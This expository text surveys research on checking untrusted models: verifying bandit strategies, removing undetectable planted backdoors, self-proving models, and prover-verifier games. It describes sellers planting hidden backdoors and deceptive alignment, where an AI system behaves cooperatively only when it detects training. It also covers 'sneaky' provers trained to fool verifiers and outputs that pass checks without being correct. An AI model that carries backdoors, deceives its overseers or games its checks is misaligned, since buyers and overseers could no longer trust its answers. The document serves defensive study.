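*Protocols for Verifying Smooth Strategies in Bandits and Games* (Christ, Reichman and Shafer, 2025) applies the same approach to decisions. It begins with the *multi-armed bandit*, in which a player repeatedly chooses among n actions with unknown average payoffs and learns about an action only by trying it. An untrusted adviser recommends a strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. The player wants to check that no other strategy is much better, without trying all n actions.

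This is impossible in general. If one action has reward 1 and all the others have reward 0, an adviser can hide the good action by claiming that every action has reward 0. The player would have to try a large share of the actions to have a good chance of finding it. Christ and colleagues therefore compare the recommendation only with *smooth* strategies, which give no single action a probability above some limit σ.

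To see why this helps, suppose the adviser states the payoff of every action, with payoffs between 0 and 1. Let n be one million and σ be 0.001, so a smooth strategy must spread its choices over at least 1,000 actions. If some smooth strategy has an expected payoff 0.1 higher than the adviser's figures imply, the adviser must have understated the payoffs of at least 100 actions, because each can contribute at most 0.001 to the difference. A random check of 30,000 actions has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The player needs more trials if payoffs vary between attempts or if the adviser understates many payoffs by a little.

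The same idea works for games with k players, each of whom has n actions. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the version that Christ and colleagues verify, players use smooth strategies and none can gain more than ε by switching to another smooth strategy. Once the other players' strategies are fixed, each player faces a bandit problem, so a verifier can check the players one at a time.

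Shafer (2025), presenting this work, gives a bound of about knσ/ε² payoff queries for the verifier, ignoring logarithms. If σ = 1/√n, the bound is k√n/ε². For two players with a million actions each and ε = 0.1, that is about 200,000 queries, whereas finding an equilibrium without a prover takes on the order of a million. The difference is much larger with many players, because the number of queries needed without a prover grows exponentially with k, while the verifier's grows linearly.

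The saving shrinks as the limit σ rises and disappears when a strategy may put all its weight on one action. The guarantee is therefore of little use in a game such as chess, where one move may be far better than the others. It suits problems with many similarly good options, such as spreading an investment over thousands of assets, where a player loses little by avoiding large bets on any one.

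## Removing planted flaws without finding them, 2022–2025

The guarantees so far concern a model's average loss, and a model with a low average loss can still be wrong on a few inputs that its trainer chose. Suppose a tax authority buys a model that screens returns for fraud. The authority may test it on fresh examples and confirm that it is right 90% of the time, but those examples are unlikely to include any of the hundred taxpayers the seller wants to protect.

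Inspecting a model may not reveal a planted flaw, or backdoor. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. Quanta Magazine (2023) noted that the work focused on relatively simple models.

An undetectable flaw can still be removed. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, borrow Zamir's comparison to handwashing, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. They apply the same treatment to every model, flawed or not. The treatment relies on what the buyer knows about the task, so the buyer doesn't have to find flaws in the model.

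### Self-correction

Suppose the correct answers follow an unknown parity function f, and a model h agrees with f on all but 1% of inputs. That 1% may be exactly the inputs the seller cares about. A parity is a linear function, which means that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) if we add inputs bit by bit without carrying and count 1 + 1 as 0. It follows that f(x) = f(x + r) + f(r). Instead of trusting h(x), a user can therefore pick a random r and compute

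h(x + r) + h(r).

If r is uniformly random, then so is x + r, whatever x is. Each of the two answers is wrong with probability at most 1%, so their sum is wrong with probability at most 2%. A majority vote over five random choices of r is wrong less than once in 10,000 times, and a vote over eleven is wrong about three times in 100 million.

This works for every x, including those on which h is always wrong. The seller cannot prevent this by choosing where to put the errors, because the seller had to finalize the model before the user picked r.

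A function is *randomly self-reducible* if anyone can compute its value at any input from its values at other inputs, each of which is uniformly random on its own. In *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024), Erata, Paradise and colleagues trace the idea to 1984, when Goldwasser and Silvio Micali used it to show that certain encryption schemes are hard to break on average if the underlying problem is hard in the worst case. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld later used it to correct programs that are right on most inputs.

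The method extends from linear functions to polynomials. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Lecture 17*, notes from an MIT course, describe the version for arithmetic modulo a prime. To find the value of a quadratic polynomial at x, the user picks a random direction b and asks the model about x + b, x + 2b and x + 3b. Each of these points is uniformly random on its own. Along the line through them, the polynomial becomes a quadratic p(t) in one variable, and every such quadratic satisfies

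p(0) = 3p(1) − 3p(2) + p(3).

If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, all three answers are right with probability at least 97%. When they are, p(0) is the correct value at x. Each attempt at a repair takes only three answers, even though a quadratic in 1,000 variables has about 500,000 coefficients. For a polynomial of degree d, each attempt takes d + 1 answers.

### What counts as a secure repair

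Real labels are often noisy, so there may be no exact rule to recover. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore define security without requiring the correct answer on every input. A *mitigator* can question the suspect model and draw clean labelled examples from the true distribution. It is secure for a family of distributions if each distribution in the family has a "canonical" source of clean models, and two conditions hold for every suspect model with a loss of at most ε₀:

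- **Accuracy:** the repaired model has a loss of at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.
- **Security:** the repaired model is distributed almost exactly as if it had come from the canonical source.

The canonical source, such as an honest training run, may depend on the true distribution but not on the suspect model. The seller's choices therefore have almost no effect on the result. The repaired model may still make mistakes, but the seller did not pick them. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case for differential privacy, with the seller's choices in place of one person's record.

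A mitigator must also be much cheaper than training from scratch, since a buyer can always get a clean model by ignoring the seller's.

The definition makes no assumption about how the seller planted the flaw. It requires the suspect model to be accurate, but the buyer can test that on about 1/ε₀² fresh examples. The buyer must also assume the true distribution belongs to the right family, and usually has no efficient way to check this.

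### Rebuilding the whole model

*Global* mitigation produces a complete clean model. Goldwasser and colleagues do this when inputs are uniformly random bit strings and the labels are close to a *Fourier-heavy* function, one whose nonzero Fourier coefficients all have size at least τ. The majority vote of three bits is an example, with τ = ½. The mitigator runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on the suspect model to list the parities with large coefficients. It then uses clean random examples to combine these parities into a weighted sum, as the verifier did in the interactive protocol.

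That verifier also had to hide test inputs among its queries, because the prover could see the queries before choosing where to lie. Here the seller has already handed over the model, so the model's answers are fixed, and the buyer can bound the share of wrong answers by measuring accuracy.

The seller cannot influence the list if the suspect model and the heavy function each have an average squared error of at most (τ/6)². In that case, no coefficient differs between the two by more than τ/3. A parity that belongs on the list therefore has a coefficient of at least 2τ/3 in the suspect model, while any other parity has a coefficient of at most τ/3. The algorithm can separate these two groups, so it returns the same list for every such model the seller could have supplied. The weights come from clean data, which the seller does not control.

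The suspect model must be very accurate. For yes-or-no labels, its loss must be at most (τ/12)², which is about 0.17% for the majority of three bits. For decision trees that read up to 10 of 1,024 bits, τ can be as small as 1/512, and the model may then be wrong on only one input in 38 million. The buyer would need more than 100 million examples to confirm that accuracy.

The limit can't be much looser with this technique. If the seller could leave a squared error of τ², it could delete one parity from the model, and a search for the model's large coefficients would not find the deleted parity.

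The mitigator runs in polynomial time, while the standard method of learning functions like these trees from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps, or 10^30 for 1,024 bits. Theorists conjecture that no polynomial-time learner exists, but the repair's security does not depend on that conjecture.

### Repairing one answer at a time

*Local* mitigation takes a single input and returns a clean answer for it. Goldwasser and colleagues construct local mitigators for inputs that are lists of real numbers, uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region such as a ball.

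The formula for parities does not work in this setting. If inputs lie between 0 and 1 and x is 0.9, then x + r is above 1 for 90% of random choices of r, and the model's measured accuracy does not cover inputs above 1. Computing h(r) + h(x − r) has a similar problem. Even when x − r stays inside the region, its distribution depends on x, so the seller may have filled the part where x − r falls with wrong answers.

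The repair for linear functions instead uses two random points on a line through x:

1. Pick a uniformly random point in the region, and draw the line from x through it to the boundary.
2. Pick a second point on this line, with a probability density proportional to its distance from x raised to the power n − 1, where n is the number of features.
3. Ask the model about both points, draw a straight line through its two answers, and extend that line back to x.
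4. Repeat with new points and take the median of the results.

The density in step 2 favours distant points because, in many dimensions, most of the volume is far out. In a 100-dimensional ball, less than one part in 10^30 of the volume lies within half the radius of the centre. With this weighting, the second point is also uniformly distributed on its own, so the model is very likely to be accurate at both points.

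Both points are usually close together near the far end of the line, so extending the line back to x multiplies small errors by about n. For an answer within δ of the canonical one, the theorem requires the model to be within δ/20n of the true label on 99% of inputs, and the labels to be equally close to a linear function. With 100 features and a tolerance of $10,000, a model of house prices would have to be within $5 of the true price for 99% of houses, and some linear formula would have to be just as accurate, which is unlikely in any real housing market.

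The seller can still control exactly where the answer falls within the tolerance δ. Goldwasser and colleagues give an improved version for labels that follow a linear function plus independent, well-behaved noise. It compares the model's answers with some clean labels and subtracts any systematic error, so the seller cannot push the average answer for x up or down. It also lowers the error growth factor from about n to about n^0.9, or from 100 to 63 for 100 features, ignoring constants.

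For polynomials of degree d, the mitigator queries the model at d + 1 points on a line through x. The savings are larger, but the errors grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)^d. For a cubic in 1,000 variables, the constants in the proof require a model about 10^18 times more accurate than the answer the user wants, which is beyond the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic.

Some growth of this kind is unavoidable if the user wants the true polynomial's value. For example, the true polynomial on a ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions might be either 0 everywhere or (1 − |x|²)², where |x| is the distance from the centre. These two polynomials differ by 1 at the centre but by less than 0.0001 almost everywhere else, because nearly all points lie close to the surface. A model that always answers 0 is extremely accurate in both cases, and no number of queries to it can reveal the right answer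 at the centre.

The three repairs require the following resources, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here s controls the confidence and ε is the extra error that the buyer allows in the repaired model:

| Labels close to | Result | Clean examples | Questions to the model | Learning without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function | Whole model | s/(τ²ε) | Polynomial in n, 1/τ and s | n^(log n) steps at degree log n |
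| A linear function | One answer | None (basic version) | s | n examples |
| A polynomial of degree d | One answer | None | ds | At least n^(c·d) examples, for some constant c |

The linear repair has little practical value, because a buyer with a few hundred clean examples could fit 100 weights directly. The polynomial repair saves much more data, but few models are accurate enough for it.

These mitigators need only the model's answers, not its code, and their security proof relies on the structure of the true labels and the model's overall accuracy. The repair would still work even if the seller scrambled the code, or kept the weights secret and only let the buyer query the model, provided the model's answers stayed fixed.

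### A game with a random trigger

Access to the code might allow other defences. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has the complete code and must decide whether one particular input activates a flaw. They define a game for a class of functions:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and a function f from the class.
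2. Chance draws an input x* from the distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* from the class that differs from f at x*, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and must tell which.

The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who could choose it could also swap the roles of the original and flawed functions, and the defender could only guess which was which. This attacker is therefore weaker than the one Goldwasser and colleagues consider, who may target any input. But this attacker still chooses the distribution and the true function, and the defender gets no clean labels.

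With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is about the larger of ½ and 1 − c·d·ε, where d is the VC dimension of the class and c is a constant. Reliable defence is therefore possible only if ε is well below 1/d. The VC dimension also determines how many examples learning takes, and Christiano and colleagues conclude that defence is exactly as hard as learning in this setting.

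The defender's winning strategy is to relearn the function from a sample so small that it probably misses the flaw. Suppose d = 100 and ε is one in a million. The defender draws 200,000 random inputs and labels them with the function it received. The chance that f and f* differ on any of these inputs is at most 20%. The defender then uses this sample to predict the label of the given input, with a method that errs at most 0.05% of the time on random inputs. It repeats this with fresh samples and reports a flaw if most predictions differ from the function's label for the given input. With a few thousand repetitions, the defender wins more than 99.8% of the time.

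This prediction method takes exponential time. If a class is efficiently learnable, the defender can use an efficient learner instead, so the class is also efficiently defendable. Christiano and colleagues prove in the random oracle model that the converse is false, and in this sense defence is strictly easier than learning. Their proof uses a class of random functions that differ so much from one another that the attacker can never find a valid f*. They regard this example as somewhat contrived and have not found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

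Decision trees are a more natural case where defence is at least much faster than learning. When inputs are uniformly random bit strings, the defender only needs to run the tree once on the given input and count how many bits the tree reads before answering.

For example, suppose a tree has at most 1,000 possible end points. At most one input in 2^20 reaches a given end point that requires reading 20 or more bits, so a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching any of these end points. Suppose also that f and f* give different answers at x*. They then differ on every input that follows the same two paths through the two trees. If f reads k bits on x* and f* reads k*, these inputs are at least 1/2^(k + k*) of all inputs. If ε is below 1/2^40, then k + k* must be above 40, so at least one of the paths is longer than 20. The path in f is almost never that long, because the trigger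 is random. The defender can therefore report a flaw whenever the tree reads 20 or more bits and be wrong less than 0.1% of the time in either case.

For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, however, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when the flaw affects only one input out of 2^n. The proof assumes that one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation* exist. Such an obfuscator rewrites programs so that, if two programs behave the same way, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed one from well-studied hardness assumptions in 2021.

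This impossibility result does not contradict the repairs described above. In the proof, the original function looks random, so its values at other inputs give no usable information about its value at x*. If the defender knew that the original function was a parity, h(x* + r) + h(r) would give the correct value at x*, however well the attacker had obfuscated the code.

Christiano and colleagues study this game as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively when it detects signs that it is in training and uncooperatively otherwise. They point out that the game requires the planted flaw to work for a random trigger, while nothing requires this of deceptive behaviour. They also doubt that relearning would be a satisfactory defence, because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive system. They are more hopeful about defences that examine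 how a model computes its answer, like the one for decision trees, and about defenders who can also see how the model was made. For example, in their impossibility proof, a defender who had the secret key used to build the flawed circuit could easily detect the trigger.

### Do real tasks have the necessary structure?

The main objection to repair by self-correction is that real tasks are not parities or polynomials. Nobody knows a formula that relates the correct diagnosis for one patient to the correct diagnoses for a few random patients, and real inputs are not uniformly distributed.

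Goldwasser and colleagues concede much of this. They call their results preliminary and prove that some assumption about the data is unavoidable. A mitigator has an advantage over a learner only because it can query the suspect model. Vitaly Feldman showed in 2009 that queries don't substantially help an agnostic learner that must succeed on every distribution, because it can draw a large enough sample, treat it as the entire distribution, and answer its own queries from it. A mitigator that worked for every distribution would therefore have little advantage over learning from scratch. The same is true if inputs are uniform but the labels have no structure, because each query then provides no more information than one labelled example.

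*Randomized smoothing* takes a majority vote over the model's answers at inputs close to x. It relies on a weaker assumption than self-correction does, that nearby inputs usually have the same label, and this is not enough against a malicious seller. A seller targeting x can make the model wrong throughout a small neighbourhood of x with no noticeable effect on its overall accuracy. Self-correction avoids this by querying the model at points spread over the whole distribution, but it needs a rule that connects those points to x.

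Such rules may be more common than the few classical examples suggest. Erata and colleagues built a program that searches for them automatically and tested it on 80 functions from science and machine learning. Using a fixed set of questions such as x + r and x − r, it found rules for 43 functions. When language models could propose other questions, it found rules for 64. One of its discoveries is the first known rule for the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is widely used in neural networks:

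σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

This is only modest evidence that trained models can be repaired. The 80 functions are known mathematical formulas, many taken from earlier work on self-testing programs. A rule for the sigmoid does not give a rule for a network that contains thousands of sigmoids, and the task the network learned may have no such rule.

Researchers have also looked for tasks that allow repair for reasons other than algebra. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) study inputs designed to fool an honestly trained model, a different threat from a planted flaw. They prove that for classification, the answers to such inputs can be corrected exactly when the inputs can be detected. For tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as writing text, they construct a case where correction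 is possible but detection is not. The correction uses far fewer examples than the original training. The proof assumes several advanced cryptographic tools, including one that allows computation on encrypted data.

A rewritten version of the paper, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), shows how much a defender can gain by doing some of its work after the input arrives, as local mitigation does. In one constructed task, a defender that trains on about K examples, and on about √K more for each batch of inputs, can withstand attackers who have on the order of K examples. If the defender must publish a fixed model instead, attackers with only slightly more than √K examples can defeat it. For K = 1 million, the extra training is about 1,000 examples per batch, ignoring constants. But Gluch and colleagues built the task around cryptography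 for the proof, so it is at least as far from an everyday task as a parity is.

In April 2026, Alam and Saalmann listed as an open problem whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way. If it were, a user could work out the right answer to one prompt from a language model's answers to several others, each of which would look like a random prompt from ordinary use.

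## Models trained to prove each answer, 2024–2025

Self-correction can make a single answer trustworthy only if some rule connects that answer to the model's answers on other inputs. Another approach is to train the model to prove each answer it gives. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea with a student, Bob, who can't solve an algebra question and gets the answer 42 from a language model. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra tests, but he doesn't know whether this answer is correct. PAC verification wouldn't help him, since it certifies only a model's average accuracy. An explanation in plain English might not help either, because language models can also produce persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

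### Sound on every input, convincing on average

A *self-proving model* gives an answer y to an input x and then replies to questions from a verifier, which accepts or rejects y. The verifier is an ordinary program written for one task. It must do less work than solving the task, because otherwise the user could compute the answer directly. On every input, it must also be complete, meaning that some honest prover always convinces it of the correct answer, and sound, meaning that no prover convinces it of a wrong answer with probability above s, the *soundness error*.

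Both conditions concern the verifier alone. Amit and colleagues require the model to do well only on average, because no trained model can realistically match the honest prover on every input. The model's *verifiability* is the probability that, on a random input, it gives an answer and convinces the verifier of it.

High verifiability implies high accuracy. If the verifier accepts an answer, the answer is either correct or wrong, so a model with verifiability β satisfies

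β = P(correct and accepted) + P(wrong and accepted) ≤ P(correct) + s.

The model's accuracy is therefore at least β − s. With β = 0.96 and s = 0.01, it is at least 95%. A user can estimate β without knowing any correct answers, by running the verifier on random inputs and counting how often it accepts.

If the model's answer to Bob's question is wrong, the verifier accepts it with probability at most 1%, regardless of the question or how the developer trained the model. The chance that an accepted answer is wrong still depends on the questions. On typical questions, at most about 4% of this model's answers are wrong and the verifier accepts at most 1% of those, so fewer than one accepted answer in 2,000 is wrong. But if the model always gets a certain kind of question wrong, every accepted answer to such a question is wrong. A user who asked one up to 100 times, stopping once the verifier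 accepted, could have up to a 63% chance of getting a wrong answer accepted. Running the check three times on each answer, with fresh random questions from the verifier, and accepting only if all three succeed would reduce the soundness error from 1% to one in a million.

The definition also covers tasks where a nearly correct answer is good enough, such as counting the primes up to some number below a billion. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of the exact count, and the verifier must reject counts that are off by more than a stated tolerance.

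### Two ways to train the model

The verifier outputs only "accept" or "reject", so a trainer can't differentiate that decision to find out how the model's weights should change. Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train the model despite this.

*Transcript Learning* has the model imitate successful proofs:

1. The trainer draws a random input, runs an honest prover with the verifier, and records the correct answer, the verifier's questions and the prover's replies.
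2. The model reads this transcript and, at each token (a digit or fragment of text) that came from the prover, assigns a probability to that token.
3. The trainer adjusts the weights to make the prover's tokens more likely. The verifier's questions don't count, because the model never has to produce them.

This increases the model's *agreement* with the honest prover, which is the probability that it gives the same answer and replies when asked the same questions. The verifier accepts every transcript in the training data, so verifiability is at least as high as agreement. It can be higher because the model may find a different valid proof.

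The method needs a supply of accepted transcripts. Doubly efficient proofs provide one because their honest prover runs in polynomial time. In other cases, the trainer may be able to choose the proof first and build the input around it. For instance, some cryptographic systems need a large prime p together with the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is hard in general, but it is easy to multiply primes together, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. But the training inputs then reflect how the trainer built them, so the model may learn patterns of the construction instead of a method that works on other inputs.

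*Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback* (RLVF) needs no honest prover:

1. The model answers a random input.
2. The trainer runs the verifier's program, and the model replies to its questions.
3. If the verifier accepts, the trainer adjusts the weights to make the model's own answer and replies more likely. If it rejects, the trainer discards the attempt.

On average, these updates point in the direction that increases verifiability fastest. The trainer doesn't need to know the correct answers. But the model learns only from its successes, so it must already succeed sometimes. If it convinces the verifier once in a million attempts, only about one in 500 batches of 2,048 attempts will contain a success. Amit and colleagues therefore suggest starting with Transcript Learning and continuing with RLVF.

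They prove a convergence theorem for Transcript Learning. The expected verifiability of the trained model is at least 1 − ε if the number of training transcripts is at least

4C²B²L²/ε².

C is the largest number of tokens the prover sends, B bounds the size of the weights, and L bounds how fast the model's log-probabilities change as the weights change. Doubling the length of the proofs may therefore require four times as many transcripts, as may halving the failure rate. The theorem assumes that some weights within the bound B give an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2. It also assumes that agreement is a concave function of the weights, so training cannot get stuck on a local peak. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally satisfy this second assumption, and they leave the convergence of RLVF to future work.

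The verifier's soundness doesn't depend on the theorem or its assumptions. If training goes badly, the user will see more rejections, but a wrong answer is no more likely to pass.

### Proving greatest common divisors

Amit and colleagues tested both methods on the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers. For 212 and 159 it is 53. The proof is a pair of whole numbers, here 1 and −1, which satisfy

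1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

The verifier checks this equation and checks that 53 divides both 212 and 159. These checks prove that 53 is the greatest common divisor, because any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides every sum of their multiples, so it divides 53 and cannot be larger. Every false claim fails at least one check, so the soundness error is zero. For example, a claim of 51 fails because 51 does not divide 212, and a claim of 1 fails because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so no coefficients give 1.

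The model was a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 6.3 million parameters. It learned from pairs of numbers up to 10,000, and the researchers measured verifiability on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
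| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the second row, the verifier rejected 39.7% of the answers. All the accepted answers were correct, so about 97% of the rejected ones must have been correct too. In these cases the model usually gave the correct GCD with the wrong coefficients. A rejection was therefore almost no evidence that the answer was wrong. Even in the last row, about two thirds of the rejected answers were correct.

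The intermediate steps come from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding both the GCD and the coefficients. The model writes the first few steps before its proof, and a simple program removes them before passing the proof to the verifier. Models trained with a fixed number of steps also proved many answers for which the algorithm requires more steps, so they had learned to do more than carry out the written steps.

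RLVF was slow. Its four million iterations took a month and four days on one graphics processor, while each run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes. The RLVF run also started from a weaker model than the one in the second row, so the table doesn't show what RLVF would add to a model that starts at 60.3%. Amit and colleagues give the weaker model's verifiability as 40% in one place and 48% in another.

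Euclid's algorithm gives both the answer and the proof in a few steps, so this task doesn't require a neural network. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to prove its answers while losing about one percentage point of accuracy. It doesn't test whether this also holds for tasks without a fast exact algorithm.

### Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards

Developers now use a method similar to RLVF on a very large scale. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which rewards a language model when its output passes a program's check. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) calls training against automatically checkable outcomes the dominant method for post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text.

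In a later version of their paper, published at NeurIPS as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025), Amit and colleagues claim that RLVR implements RLVF, with an added penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. This seems a fair description of the training rule, but it is less clear whether RLVR grew out of RLVF, because Tülu 3's developers describe their method as a simplified form of earlier work on bootstrapped reasoning and on feedback from running code. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces RLVR to Tülu 3 and another language-model project, DeepSeekMath.

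The two methods differ more in what the verifier checks. During training in Tülu 3, the program compares the model's final answer with the developer's answer key or tests whether the output obeys a stated constraint. Bob has no answer key for his new question, and the model gives him no proof to check. RLVR may well make the model more accurate, but Bob still has to rely on its average accuracy.

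Software tests are available when the model is in use, but they are rarely sound. A program that fails on 5% of inputs passes 20 random tests with probability 36%, and a program written to pass 20 known tests will always pass them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes outputs that pass the check without being correct as the only way RLVR can fail. Soundness is supposed to rule out this failure. Orr Paradise, one of the inventors of self-proving models, told students in a lecture at MIT that, in practice, verifiers "have rarely been provably sound" (*Self-Proving Models*, 2026).

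### Computer-checked mathematics

The main exception is formal mathematics, where a *proof assistant* such as Lean, a type of program, checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Amit and colleagues count models that write such proofs as self-proving models, with a verifier that reads one message and sends no queries. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) uses the same measure under another name, defining a prover's loss on a theorem as one minus the probability that its proof passes the checker.

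According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the DeepSeek-Prover models combine training on proofs that the checker has accepted with reinforcement learning from the checker's feedback. The first method resembles Transcript Learning, and the second resembles RLVF.

Such checkers handle far harder tasks than the GCD. Amit and colleagues' examples include AlphaGeometry, which proves olympiad-level geometry problems. With such a checker, a mathematician can rely on a machine-written proof without trusting the model or reading the proof. Developers have also begun to train models against program verifiers, which check that code meets a formal specification, though *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* describes this work as newer and less extensive.

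The mathematician does have to trust the checker and read the formal statement of the theorem. The checker confirms that the proof establishes that statement, but it doesn't check whether the statement means what people think it means. If someone wants to prove that every number with a certain property is even, but mistypes the property so that no number has it, the formal statement is trivially true and the checker will accept a one-line proof. Reading a statement and its definitions is usually much less work than reading the proof.

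### Games with learned verifiers

If nobody can write a verifier for a task, a developer can try to train one together with the prover. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets this up as a game about yes-or-no questions. Training rewards the verifier network for answering correctly and the prover network whenever the verifier answers yes. This rewards the prover for helping the verifier when the correct answer is yes and for misleading it when the correct answer is no.

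The result depends on who moves first:

- If the prover commits to a strategy first, its best choice is to send messages that give the verifier no information, because the verifier would exploit anything it revealed.
- If both choose at the same time, a sound and complete protocol is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. But so is a verifier that ignores the prover.
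- If the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, and the prover responds as well as it can, the equilibria are exactly the sound and complete protocols. This assumes that the verifier network is able to carry out such a protocol.

Anil and colleagues tested the game on small images in which the verifier had to decide whether a plus sign was blue. The verifier could look at only part of each image, and the prover told it where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages directly to fool it. The verifier resisted these attacks about 99% of the time, whereas such attacks always fooled a verifier trained with a cooperative prover. The researchers caution that false proofs that are hard to find may still exist, and that a system may behave unexpectedly if people use it before training reaches an equilibrium.

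Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that under more general assumptions, the equilibria of single-message games no longer match sound protocols. They restore the match with a game of several rounds in which the verifier minimises its error on the worst possible input. Training can't directly measure that error because it uses only a sample of inputs. In their main experiment, GPT-4o tried to convince the smaller GPT-4o-mini that Python programs met a written specification. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug. The best protocols improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Hammond and Adam-Day caution against reading their work as a guarantee of safety and point out that such games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

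Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied a larger version of the game to grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions, and a larger model to play two roles. The larger model was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. After each round, they retrained the verifier on the new solutions.

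The verifiers became harder to fool over successive rounds. Kirchner and colleagues attacked them with three kinds of newly trained sneaky provers. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4. These results are evidence of robustness against those attacks with that amount of training. Soundness, as Amit and colleagues define it, covers every possible prover. Kirchner and colleagues say there is no simple way to test a learned verifier even against all provers from one model family.

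Their helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a loss they call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes avoiding this tax by having one model solve the problem and training another to write a checkable proof of the first model's answer.

Using an existing language model as the verifier, without further training, is simpler but offers even less assurance. When *Trust but Verify* (2026) tested this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the verifier's verdicts were little better than chance. The verifier didn't know enough about the subjects to tell a good argument from a bad one.

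*Verify to Amplify* (2026) is a theoretical study of verifiers that learn from corrections to their mistakes. It shows that a learner may have to accept more wrong proofs to reject fewer correct ones. If the learner only sees transcripts of a perfect verifier, it may need more examples by a factor proportional to the VC dimension of the class of possible verifiers. The analysis assumes that this class contains a perfect verifier and that the feedback has no errors, and neither is likely for a task that people cannot define precisely.

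### Tasks with no known verifier

In principle, Shamir's theorem provides a verifier for any yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory. This includes many questions that no known algorithm can solve efficiently, but for those the honest prover may need more computing time than anyone has. Transcript Learning would then have no transcripts to train on, and a model trained with RLVF might never succeed.

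Answers to many everyday requests can't be proved correct because nobody can state exactly what a correct answer is. Hammond and Adam-Day give the example of programming tasks that rely on ordinary language and unstated knowledge about the world. Lean can check that a program sorts a list, but not that a booking website does what its owner had in mind. Summaries, essays and legal advice have the same problem. A medical diagnosis is either right or wrong, but it may depend on facts missing from the patient's record, in which case no calculation from the record can prove it.

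Each verifier currently needs its own self-proving model. Paradise lists as an open problem whether a single model could learn to convince any verifier in some broad class when given that verifier's code. That would remove the need to train a new model for each task, but someone would still have to write a sound verifier. For an essay or a summary, the only standard of correctness may be a person's judgement, which a protocol can use as input but cannot compute.

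## Proofs that depend on human judgement, 2018–2026

Suppose an AI system drafts a contract of 1,000 clauses and claims that every clause is fair. A lawyer can judge any one clause, but reading them all may take too long. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use contracts as an example of work that needs human verdicts but for which only a few are practical to obtain. An interactive proof would help if the AI system could use it to convince a lawyer who had read only a few clauses.

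Classical interactive proofs don't cover this case, because they need the whole task to be written as a program. Shamir's proof that IP = PSPACE, for instance, turns a program's logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes the product xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The verifier then tests the resulting formula at random numbers, such as x = 17. The lawyer's judgement can't be tested this way, because it is defined only when each of a clause's conditions is either true or false.

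Theorists model the lawyer as an *oracle*, a source of answers that a protocol can consult but not look inside. A result *relativizes* if it remains true when all the parties can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Shamir's theorem does not relativize, and it fails for almost every randomly chosen oracle. According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks a result on interactive proofs has to relativize to matter for AI safety, because nobody can write human judgement down as a formula. Self-proving models avoid this problem because their verifier is an ordinary program.

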